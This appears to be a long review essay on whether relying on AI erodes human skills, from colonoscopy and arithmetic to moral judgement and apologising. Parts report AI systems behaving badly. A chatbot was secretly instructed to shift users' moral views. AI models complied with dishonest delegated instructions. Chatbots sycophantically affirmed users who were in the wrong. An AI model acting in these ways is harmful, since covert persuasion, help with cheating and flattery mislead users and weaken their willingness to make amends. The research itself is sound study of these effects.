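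In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI's box may search each frame less carefully and attend more to exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong, for example by scheduling regular practice without it. But the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed trials to determine whether the effect was real.

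### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 examinations. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a quicker measure that needs no laboratory analysis.

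The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure, 0.69, is below that interval, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but they do not rule out a smaller loss.

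Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish researchers tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian researchers tested doctors after they had stopped. If so, the effect may disappear once people stop relying on AI, and it might disappear for the brother too if he stopped.

However, timing can't be the whole explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived kept their high detection rates, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. But doctors may have improved through ordinary experience over those three years, which could have hidden some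 loss of skill.

The same problem is worse for learners. By the last period, the less experienced Norwegian doctors had many more months of practice, yet after adjustment they were barely better than at the start. Nobody can tell whether they would have improved more without AI, because the study had no comparison group that trained without it. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled randomised trials and found that trainees detected more adenomas with the AI on, but these trials don't answer the question because none of the researchers tested the trainees later with it off.

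*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later performance of six endoscopists and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. With only six people, a difference in talent could easily produce that result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a broader review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

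### Fractions and reading

Randomised trials deal with many of these problems because participants are assigned the help at random. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three online trials with 1,222 American adults.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Those in the AI group could use a chatbot, GPT-5, for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes or less, and pay did not depend on the number of correct answers.

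The table gives the results for the unaided problems at the end of each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved by AI group | Solved by controls | Skipped by AI group | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

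All these differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in experiment 2.

The 17-point gap in experiment 1 is probably too large because of how the researchers chose whom to analyse. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only six of the 191 people with AI. The comparison therefore left out most of the weakest controls but kept their counterparts in the AI group.

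In experiment 2, with 667 new participants, Liu and colleagues corrected this by giving everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and using those to decide whom to exclude. Each group lost 41 people, about one in eight. The researchers also gave the controls a side panel showing solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the final problems. Otherwise, only the AI group would have been distracted by something vanishing from the screen.

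The gap shrank to six points. It persisted among people who had solved all three pretest problems, with 78% for the AI group and 85% for the controls, although the researchers' participant counts for this check don't quite add up. Experiment 2 gives the better estimate of the effect on fractions. That effect is small by the usual standards of psychology, but it came from a very short period of use.

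Experiment 3 had 201 people read pairs of short texts and answer questions in the style of the SAT, an American college entrance test. A typical question asked how the author of one text would respond to the other. The AI group had the chatbot for five questions and then answered three alone. On those three, they again solved fewer and gave up more often than the control group. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to a quarrel, because the reader has to work out what somebody else thinks. But nobody in the task has hurt feelings, and the right answer is always one of four options.

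### Less ability or less effort

At least in the fraction experiments, skipped problems counted as wrong answers, so the lower scores combine failed attempts with problems people didn't try. In experiment 1, the AI group's skip rate was nine percentage points higher than the control group's, which could account for up to about half of the gap in correct answers. Participants also had little reason to persist, since they were paid the same whether or not they did. The results therefore don't establish what they could have done with more at stake.

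Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Getting answers within seconds may make ordinary effort feel slow, and people who never struggle through a problem may not find out that they can. Both are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

The study also did not test whether the effect lasts, because the unaided problems came immediately after the chatbot was removed. The results are also better evidence of missed practice than of the loss of an old skill. The controls had just worked through a dozen similar problems and learned from their mistakes, while many people in the AI group had not. If that explains the gap, the AI group might close it by practising a few more problems.

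How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In experiment 2, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the controls. The 12% who reported not using the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had not differed significantly on the pretest.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the chatbot solved fractions by themselves, just as the controls did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Ignoring a chatbot can hardly have taught them more than not having one, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

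### Tutors and logic puzzles

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the kind of help at random. Hamsa Bastani and her co-authors did this in a 2025 trial with high school students practising mathematics, as Liu and colleagues report. Students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor, which supported students' own work, only partly reduced the harm. The trial is better evidence that an assistant's design matters than the results from the hint-takers. Its participants were also teenagers still learning the subject, which makes it closer to the daughter's situation than any study of experienced doctors.

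In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help instead. Participants put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, for 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money, so these participants still had a reason to try after the help was withdrawn.

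The analysis covered 124 people in three groups, all of which improved. The average gain was 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. Never-skilling would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, which looks for a difference in one direction and accepts up to a 10% risk of a false alarm. In the final phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

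Wu and colleagues then examined which behaviour was associated with learning. They estimated each person's ability before and after from accuracy and speed together, and modelled the change as depending on initial ability and "solo share", the fraction of the time on a puzzle that someone spent working alone before first asking for help. People with a higher solo share improved more. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher predicted accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of requests for help was not associated with improvement after controlling for initial ability.

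For the brother, this would mean that how often he consults an assistant matters less than whether he consults it too soon. He might do well to think about the dinner for ten minutes before he opens the chatbot. But participants again chose how long to think, and people who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer and learn faster. The interval around the estimated benefit also only just excludes zero.

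### How far this carries over to quarrels

None of these researchers tested moral skill. Whether their results apply to it depends on how closely moral skill resembles flying, searching a bowel or adding fractions, and that differs among the brother's five abilities.

Noticing is the interpersonal skill with the closest parallels in these studies. A pilot has to notice a failed instrument when no alarm sounds, an endoscopist has to notice a growth that software hasn't marked, and the brother has to notice that his sister has gone quiet. But the machines in the pilot and endoscopy studies detected problems themselves, which a chatbot rarely does during a quarrel. Those results would apply more directly to an earpiece or camera that monitored the conversation for him.

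Facing her reaction looks a little like a manual skill, since he has to do it at once and without much deliberation. If it were one, the pilots' results would be encouraging, because a person who had learned it well could keep it through years without much practice. But this is speculation, and staying calm while someone cries may have little in common with controlling a plane's airspeed.

Liu's controls learned partly because they saw the correct solution whenever they got a fraction problem wrong. The brother has no answer key for judging what he owes her, so he may write forty clumsy apologies without finding out what was wrong with them, and could become more confident in his bad habits. If so, he would lose little by giving up unaided practice, and might even learn more from reading good drafts. But the lack of an answer key also makes it harder to catch the assistant's mistakes.

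Feedback on an apology is also slow and unreliable. His sister may say that everything is fine and then not invite him for Christmas. Apologising is more like performing a colonoscopy than solving a fractions problem in this respect, because a doctor who misses a growth usually gets no sign of it that day. This leaves room for complacency, since weak drafts and missed growths both look like successes at first. He would get quicker feedback if he apologised in person and could see his sister's face.

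The brother's everyday practice with other people may help him keep his skills, whereas none of the 16 pilots had recently practised navigating by beacons. He is more like the Japanese doctors, who kept examining some patients without AI and whose performance did not decline. But the Polish doctors also kept examining patients without AI, and their detection rate fell, so regular unaided work may not always be enough to preserve a skill.

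The drop in persistence that Liu and colleagues found could be smaller or larger when the task is apologising to a sister. The participants were strangers earning about three dollars, with little reason to persist with fractions. Most people care more about their sisters, so they may try harder. But apologising is unpleasant in a way that fractions aren't, and someone who is ashamed of what he did may be glad of any excuse to stop thinking about it. The experiments can't settle this because they didn't vary how much participants cared about the result.

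Hints may also protect skills less in a quarrel than in mathematics. A student who gets the hint "find a common denominator" still has to do the arithmetic. If an assistant asks the brother, "Did she tell you about her job in confidence?", it has already done much of the noticing and some of the judging for him. He still has to decide what to say to her, but he may need someone to ask the question next time too.

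## Experiments on people who take moral advice from a chatbot

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, not because one sees the reasons for it. Many philosophers find this odd. By contrast, a pupil who copies the answer to a fractions problem misses some practice, but nobody thinks it strange that she believes the answer. According to *A plea for moral deference*, philosophers have described moral deference as "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". Psychologists have recently begun to test whether people defer to chatbots in this way.

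### What might be wrong with taking someone's word for it

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, published ten years before ChatGPT was released, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Most people trust a map app's directions to a restaurant, but Howell thinks something is wrong with a person who trusts the moral app's answers in the same way, even if those answers are always right.

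For Howell, whether someone is deferring depends on why they still hold a belief. Suppose the brother who gave away his sister's secret asks a chatbot whether he wronged her. It answers that the news was hers to tell, and he sees at once that this is true. The chatbot prompted his belief, but he isn't deferring, because he now holds it for his own reasons. He would be deferring if he believed it only because the chatbot said so. Deference is hard to study because reading the conversation wouldn't show which case it was.

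Some kinds of deference trouble Howell more than others. He sees little wrong with giving up meat because a scientist says animals suffer, since the scientist supplies only a fact. He is more uneasy about a believer who asks a priest whether honesty or honouring his parents should win in a particular case, although the priest is applying values the believer already holds. He is most troubled when people take on a value they never had. The brother's question is like the believer's, because the brother already thinks people should keep confidences.

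Howell argues that virtue joins beliefs to feelings and motives, while deference provides only the belief. Someone who hears from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe it and still be bored by it. That does no great harm, but a person who knew only by report that suffering is bad might not care when he saw it. Howell also compares virtues to skills such as tennis, which nobody can acquire by deference alone. Unlike skill, however, virtue requires the right motives. A tennis champion can prefer shopping to playing, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child is not virtuous, however capable.

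The philosopher Alison Hills thinks deference leaves out understanding. In her account, summarised in *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), people who understand why an act is wrong have six abilities. They can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, and they can do both in another similar case. People develop these abilities through practice and can't get them from a verdict alone. If a chatbot tells the brother that he owes his sister an apology, he may know that he does and still not see that he owes one to the colleague whose pregnancy he mentioned at lunch.

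Both arguments are mainly about never-skilling. They explain why someone who always defers won't develop good judgment, but explain less about how someone who already has it could lose it.

### When deferring is reasonable

Both philosophers accept that people should sometimes defer. Howell says his account doesn't rule out deferring often, because a person who defers may be doing the right thing while being less than ideal. Hills compares the problem to drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't copy her. Similarly, some people should practise their own judgment, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. Jones thinks he should take women's word for the rest.

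*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, accepts that hearing a verdict gives a person knowledge without understanding. But it doesn't follow that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. For example, the brother gains no insight by refusing to hear that he was wrong.

Hills also reports the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's argument that there may be nothing wrong with deference itself. The examples that make it look bad often involve people who don't know the most basic moral truths, or questions so disputed that nobody could identify a reliable adviser. In other examples, the person seems to want to avoid responsibility. The brother can't work out what he owes his sister, so on this view he does nothing wrong by asking. It would be different if he asked so that he could tell himself the decision wasn't his.

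### The laptop promised to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of people in the United Kingdom that used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds out that it would fetch $300 online. Participants moved a slider to show what the seller should do, on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

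In Study 1, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice said that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice said that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice.

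The advice influenced participants about as much whether they thought the adviser was human or not, with no significant difference, although they rated the human as more reliable. The study is too small to show that the two were equally persuasive, because the margin of error on the comparison is almost as large as the effect of the advice. However, in a dissertation on both everyday dilemmas and dilemmas about sacrificing lives, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had comparable effects.

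Study 2 tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants answered one of two dilemmas, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the helpful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the original dilemma, and participants answered that dilemma again.

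Participants' answers moved by 18.5 points on average. This figure counts movement away from the advice as well as towards it, so it overstates how far people followed the advice. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish answer, whether AdviceAI had been helpful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them between 6 and 11 points the other way. Landes and colleagues picked these two dilemmas because advice had clearly affected answers to them in Study 1, so the shifts might be smaller for other dilemmas.

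In Study 3, the researchers varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version and then received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got the same reasons as before. Another got only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

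The recommendation without reasons moved people 7 points towards selling online. Adding good reasons did not significantly change the shift. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise.

### Were these people deferring?

Landes and colleagues infer that something other than the reasons changed participants' minds, because good reasons worked no better than none. The adviser's record didn't matter either. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and accept it unless something is obviously wrong with it. They think this is too little thought to improve anyone's moral understanding.

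This may be right, but the studies leave room for other explanations. One is that good reasons helped a little. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of roughly 9 points in people's final answers, so they could easily have missed a 3-point difference.

A more serious problem is that participants could already see the reasons. The case for an extra $100 is obvious, and the "good" reasons added little beyond suggestions for spending it. A bare recommendation might have prompted people to take the money more seriously, and they might then have changed their minds for a reason they found themselves, which Howell wouldn't call deference. No group reread the dilemma and answered again without advice, so nobody knows how much people's answers would have changed on second thoughts alone.

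The result of Study 2 is also hard to explain as ordinary deference, since people normally defer to someone because they think that person knows better. These participants had just watched AdviceAI recommend potted plants for a problem at work, yet their judgments shifted as much as everyone else's. They may have treated the recommendation as a mere suggestion, without any view about whether AdviceAI knew better.

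Participants' own accounts don't establish why they changed their minds. Those who got good reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink. In Study 3, participants mostly denied that the chatbot had affected their answer or that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. They may have been unaware of why they changed their minds, or unwilling to admit it.

The researchers could extend the experiment by telling participants, after their second answer, that a fault had made AdviceAI pick its recommendation at random. People who had relied on the recommendation should then return to their first answer, while people who had found their own reason for the second answer should keep it.

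### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

Another experiment, with a much harder choice, also found that giving reasons for the advice made no difference. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some versions included an argument, and some attributed the advice to a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT. The table shows how many then thought pushing him was right.

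| Named adviser | Advised to push, with argument | Advised to push, no argument | Advised not to push, with argument | Advised not to push, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

These effects are very large, but they may be inflated because the researchers dropped everyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid no attention to the advice would have been more likely to fail that check. The researchers ran the experiment in May 2023 with answers ChatGPT had given in December 2022, and they note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

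Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find it distressing to choose between two terrible outcomes, so they accept any recommendation that ends the distress and justify it to themselves later. As evidence, the researchers point out that among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT considered ChatGPT a weaker moral authority but found the same advice more plausible. The researchers think these people made up for the lack of authority by persuading themselves that the advice was good. Participants may instead have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been impressed by a coherent answer. The experiment neither measured nor varied distress, so the researchers' explanation remains a conjecture.

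*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the escape theory. ChatGPT argued against whatever answer each of 130 people first gave to two trolley dilemmas, and roughly a third reversed their judgment in each. People who felt less confident or found the decision harder were more likely to change their minds, while trust in AI and experience with chatbots didn't predict who would change. The theory predicts this pattern, but uncertain people also have good reason to listen to an opposing argument. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower cognitive functioning were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position, and they may have been offloading some of the thinking.

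*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the finding that reasons don't matter. In the experiment, participants heard what they believed was an AI system answer 18 moral dilemmas before answering each one aloud. The voice was a recording played by a human assistant, and on 12 of the dilemmas it chose an option that violated accepted norms. People agreed with it considerably more when it added a sentence or two of ethical justification than when it gave only its answer. With justifications, it swayed them about as much as a group of six people who all gave the same wrong-seeming answer.

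This could be because a dozen peculiar verdicts in a row seem like a malfunction unless someone explains them. Landes and Krügel gave people a single recommendation about one dilemma, which may be easier to accept on trust. If so, an assistant's reasons might matter more to someone who consults it every week than these one-off experiments suggest.

### Which advisers people choose

People also seem to care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a values questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas. Suppose a participant valued caring for others above achievement and had to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One adviser would tell her to choose the family time because being present is how she cares for her children. Another would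 give the same advice, but because declining now would leave her free for a bigger offer later. The third would tell her to take the promotion because the extra money was how she would care for her children in the long run.

When participants chose an adviser, they most often picked the third kind (40% of choices), which shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. People who pick such an adviser may want help with thinking and not just a verdict. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because they already agreed with its recommendation.

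The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks. Participants also rejected all three advisers more often when choosing one to act for them (38% of choices) than when choosing one to consult (12%).

These results are compatible with those of Landes and Krügel. Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not whether the advice changed anyone's judgment, and people who prefer an adviser who gives good reasons can still be swayed by one who gives none.

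### Two weeks later

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of the advice. The exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong and followed up with 47 of them about two weeks later. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. Four of the conversations were about the act being rated, and four were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

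The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people without revealing this. It argued for leniency when someone rated an act above the midpoint and for a stricter view when they rated it below. It did this mostly by asking questions and raising considerations the person might have missed.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for a stricter view, as it did with only 26 of the people who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Average ratings stayed almost the same after neutral conversations. Participants' views on punishing the offenders changed much less consistently.

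Persuasion probably explains the immediate changes, but it is less clear how much of the later changes it explains. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings in the neutral condition. The high ratings hadn't moved right after the conversation, but by the follow-up they had fallen even without persuasion, so some of the apparent lasting effect may be drift.

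The researchers also compared the two conditions with an index, but this doesn't solve the problem because they scored the conditions differently. For the persuaded ratings, they counted any movement towards the middle as a success, whether up or down. For the neutral ratings, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift in the two directions would cancel out.

Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the persuasion. That evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person. A chatbot secretly instructed to change people's minds also differs from an ordinary assistant, which is more likely to be sycophantic. The study is better evidence of what a manipulative company could do than of what happens when the brother asks for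 advice.

### Sharing the blame with a machine

The brother might also consult an assistant to feel less responsible. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person.

Tontrup and Sprigman tested this motive with ChatGPT in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. They gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and someone else. Participants could involve ChatGPT, which completed the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose to do this even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible.

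Participants were more likely to involve ChatGPT if they were generous rather than selfish, or if they thought it bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel guiltier about keeping the money, so they gain more from sharing the blame. But participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so some may have first decided to keep most of the money and then involved it to share the blame. In that case, ChatGPT made them more comfortable with their choice without making the choice more selfish.

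People may also cheat more when they delegate. Only 5% of participants cheated when they did a task themselves, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, but far more did when they delegated it to AI. Human agents often refused blatantly dishonest instructions and fully complied only about 25 to 40% of the time, while the AI models usually complied.

All of this affects who gets to practise, though none of it is a loss of skill. If the brother asked a friend to write a grudging apology for him, the friend might tell him to do better, whereas an assistant may just write it. And if he delegates because he feels guilty, he avoids the discomfort that might have made him think about what the dinner was like for his sister.

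### What an unaided test of moral reasoning would look like

A change of opinion doesn't show that someone has become worse at moral reasoning. Someone who decides after reading advice that it's fine to sell the laptop online may reason about promises as well as before, or better if the advice made him think. Participants in the Hong Kong study gave their final ratings without the chatbot, but they were still rating the same eight acts. The study would have needed new cases to test whether anyone had become worse at judging.

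Researchers could use Hills's six abilities to design such a test. They could randomly assign people to one of three groups for several months. One group would take their everyday dilemmas to an assistant that gave only verdicts, another to an assistant that also gave reasons, and the third would have no assistant. They would then remove the assistants, wait a few weeks, and give everyone unfamiliar cases.

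One case might involve a woman who has agreed to rent her spare room to her cousin and then gets a higher offer from a colleague. Participants would say what she should do and explain why in their own words. The researchers would then change one detail at a time. If the cousin has already found another flat, the promise matters much less, and a person who understands why promises bind should take this into account. If the colleague has red hair, their advice shouldn't change. This would show whether participants respond to the details that matter, without the researchers having to decide whether the woman should keep her word. The researchers would still have to decide which details matter, but people are more likely to agree about that.

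Hills's account predicts that the group given verdicts without reasons would do worse on the new cases than the group with no assistant. If both groups did equally well, a few months of deference would look fairly harmless, at least for this kind of reasoning. The group given reasons might do best, because its members would have seen many explanations they could reuse.

Participants could do well on this test and still lack part of moral skill. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's list is too narrow because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. A man whose own secret was exposed may notice something in his sister's face that no written case would teach him to see. Howell would add that a person can give perfect answers about promises and feel no reluctance to break one. The researchers could test for this reluctance by having participants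 agree to sell something to one another and then arranging for a higher offer.

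## Experiments on people who discuss a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot

Most participants in the experiments on moral advice judged somebody else's dilemma, but the brother has a quarrel of his own and would like to hear that he did nothing very bad. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots tell people like him what they want to hear, and tested whether hearing it makes people less willing to apologise.

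### How often chatbots side with the user

Earlier researchers mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study whether chatbots affirm the users themselves, which they call social sycophancy. A chatbot can flatter a user even while disagreeing with what he typed. For example, if the brother writes that he thinks he did something wrong, the chatbot might reply that he did what was right for him.

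The researchers tested 11 models on three kinds of text. One kind, the closest to the brother's case, was a set of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They picked only posts where the top-voted comment blamed the writer, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. One writer had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park because there were no bins. The top comment explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

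The models differed widely. Gemini cleared 18% of the writers and Qwen cleared 79%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The 51% average is also rather artificial, because the models could output only a verdict, without the explanation the brother would get. A model answering at random would clear about half the writers too, so 51% could reflect poor judgment as easily as flattery. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to know how often the models blame writers whom readers had cleared, but the main results exclude those posts.

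A set of 3,027 general requests for advice gives better evidence of bias, because people had answered the same questions. The paper's best-known claim, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", also comes from this set. The figure is a difference in percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative one. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the full counts. Among replies that took a clear side, humans affirmed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time. The models' average is about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* understated the gap by reporting that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a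 human to affirm the user.

However, most replies took no clear side and answered the question without commenting on what the user had done. The researchers set aside between 57% and 86% of each model's replies, and 69% of the human ones, because raters could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. Most of the models still leaned towards the user. Clear approval made up about 12% of all human replies, 19% of GPT-4o's and 39% of GPT-5's, though two of the smaller models did not exceed the human rate.

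In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's objection that highly rated online comments may not capture how people talk in real life, where humans are likely to flatter too. For example, the brother's best friend might well tell him that his sister is overreacting.

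In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers argue that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect the AI to play. Many people see it as a neutral outsider, so the researchers compared it with people who had no stake in the quarrel. They add that the result held when they replaced Reddit's voters with paid online workers, and that it is an open question whether friends would differ more or less from chatbots. This is a fair answer for someone who wants an impartial opinion from a chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether the brother gets worse advice from a chatbot than he would have got from his friend.

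### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025, and their developers have released several generations since. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models by release date and found that every one offered users more supporting considerations than opposing ones. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy had not changed significantly.

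Recent models do better on other tests, but those tests measure something else. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older probes that check, for example, whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts an answer when the user pushes back. Recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored zero on nearly all of them, which the paper treats as a sign that the probes have become too easy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own automated audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a 1-to-10 scale where lower scores mean less sycophancy. The audit looks for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a chatbot that politely left the sister out of its answer might do well on it.

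How people access a model also matters. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chat apps with the programming interfaces that researchers usually use, for four newer models including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. The brother uses the app, so even an up-to-date laboratory figure may not describe the responses he gets. The 51% figure is best read as a result about 2025 models.

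### Imagined and real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a situation taken from the Reddit forum. In one situation, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. When she hears the news, she cries for the rest of the day. Half the participants read an AI reply that called him thoughtful and said he had handled things as cautiously as he could. The other half read that he was in the wrong, and that such insensitivity was probably part of the reason his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family.

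The third experiment used real quarrels. The researchers recruited 800 people who had been through something very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party or telling a friend's crush about the friend's feelings. Each participant described what had happened and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

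Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right. They also rated three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after the agreeable chatbot than after the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

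| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

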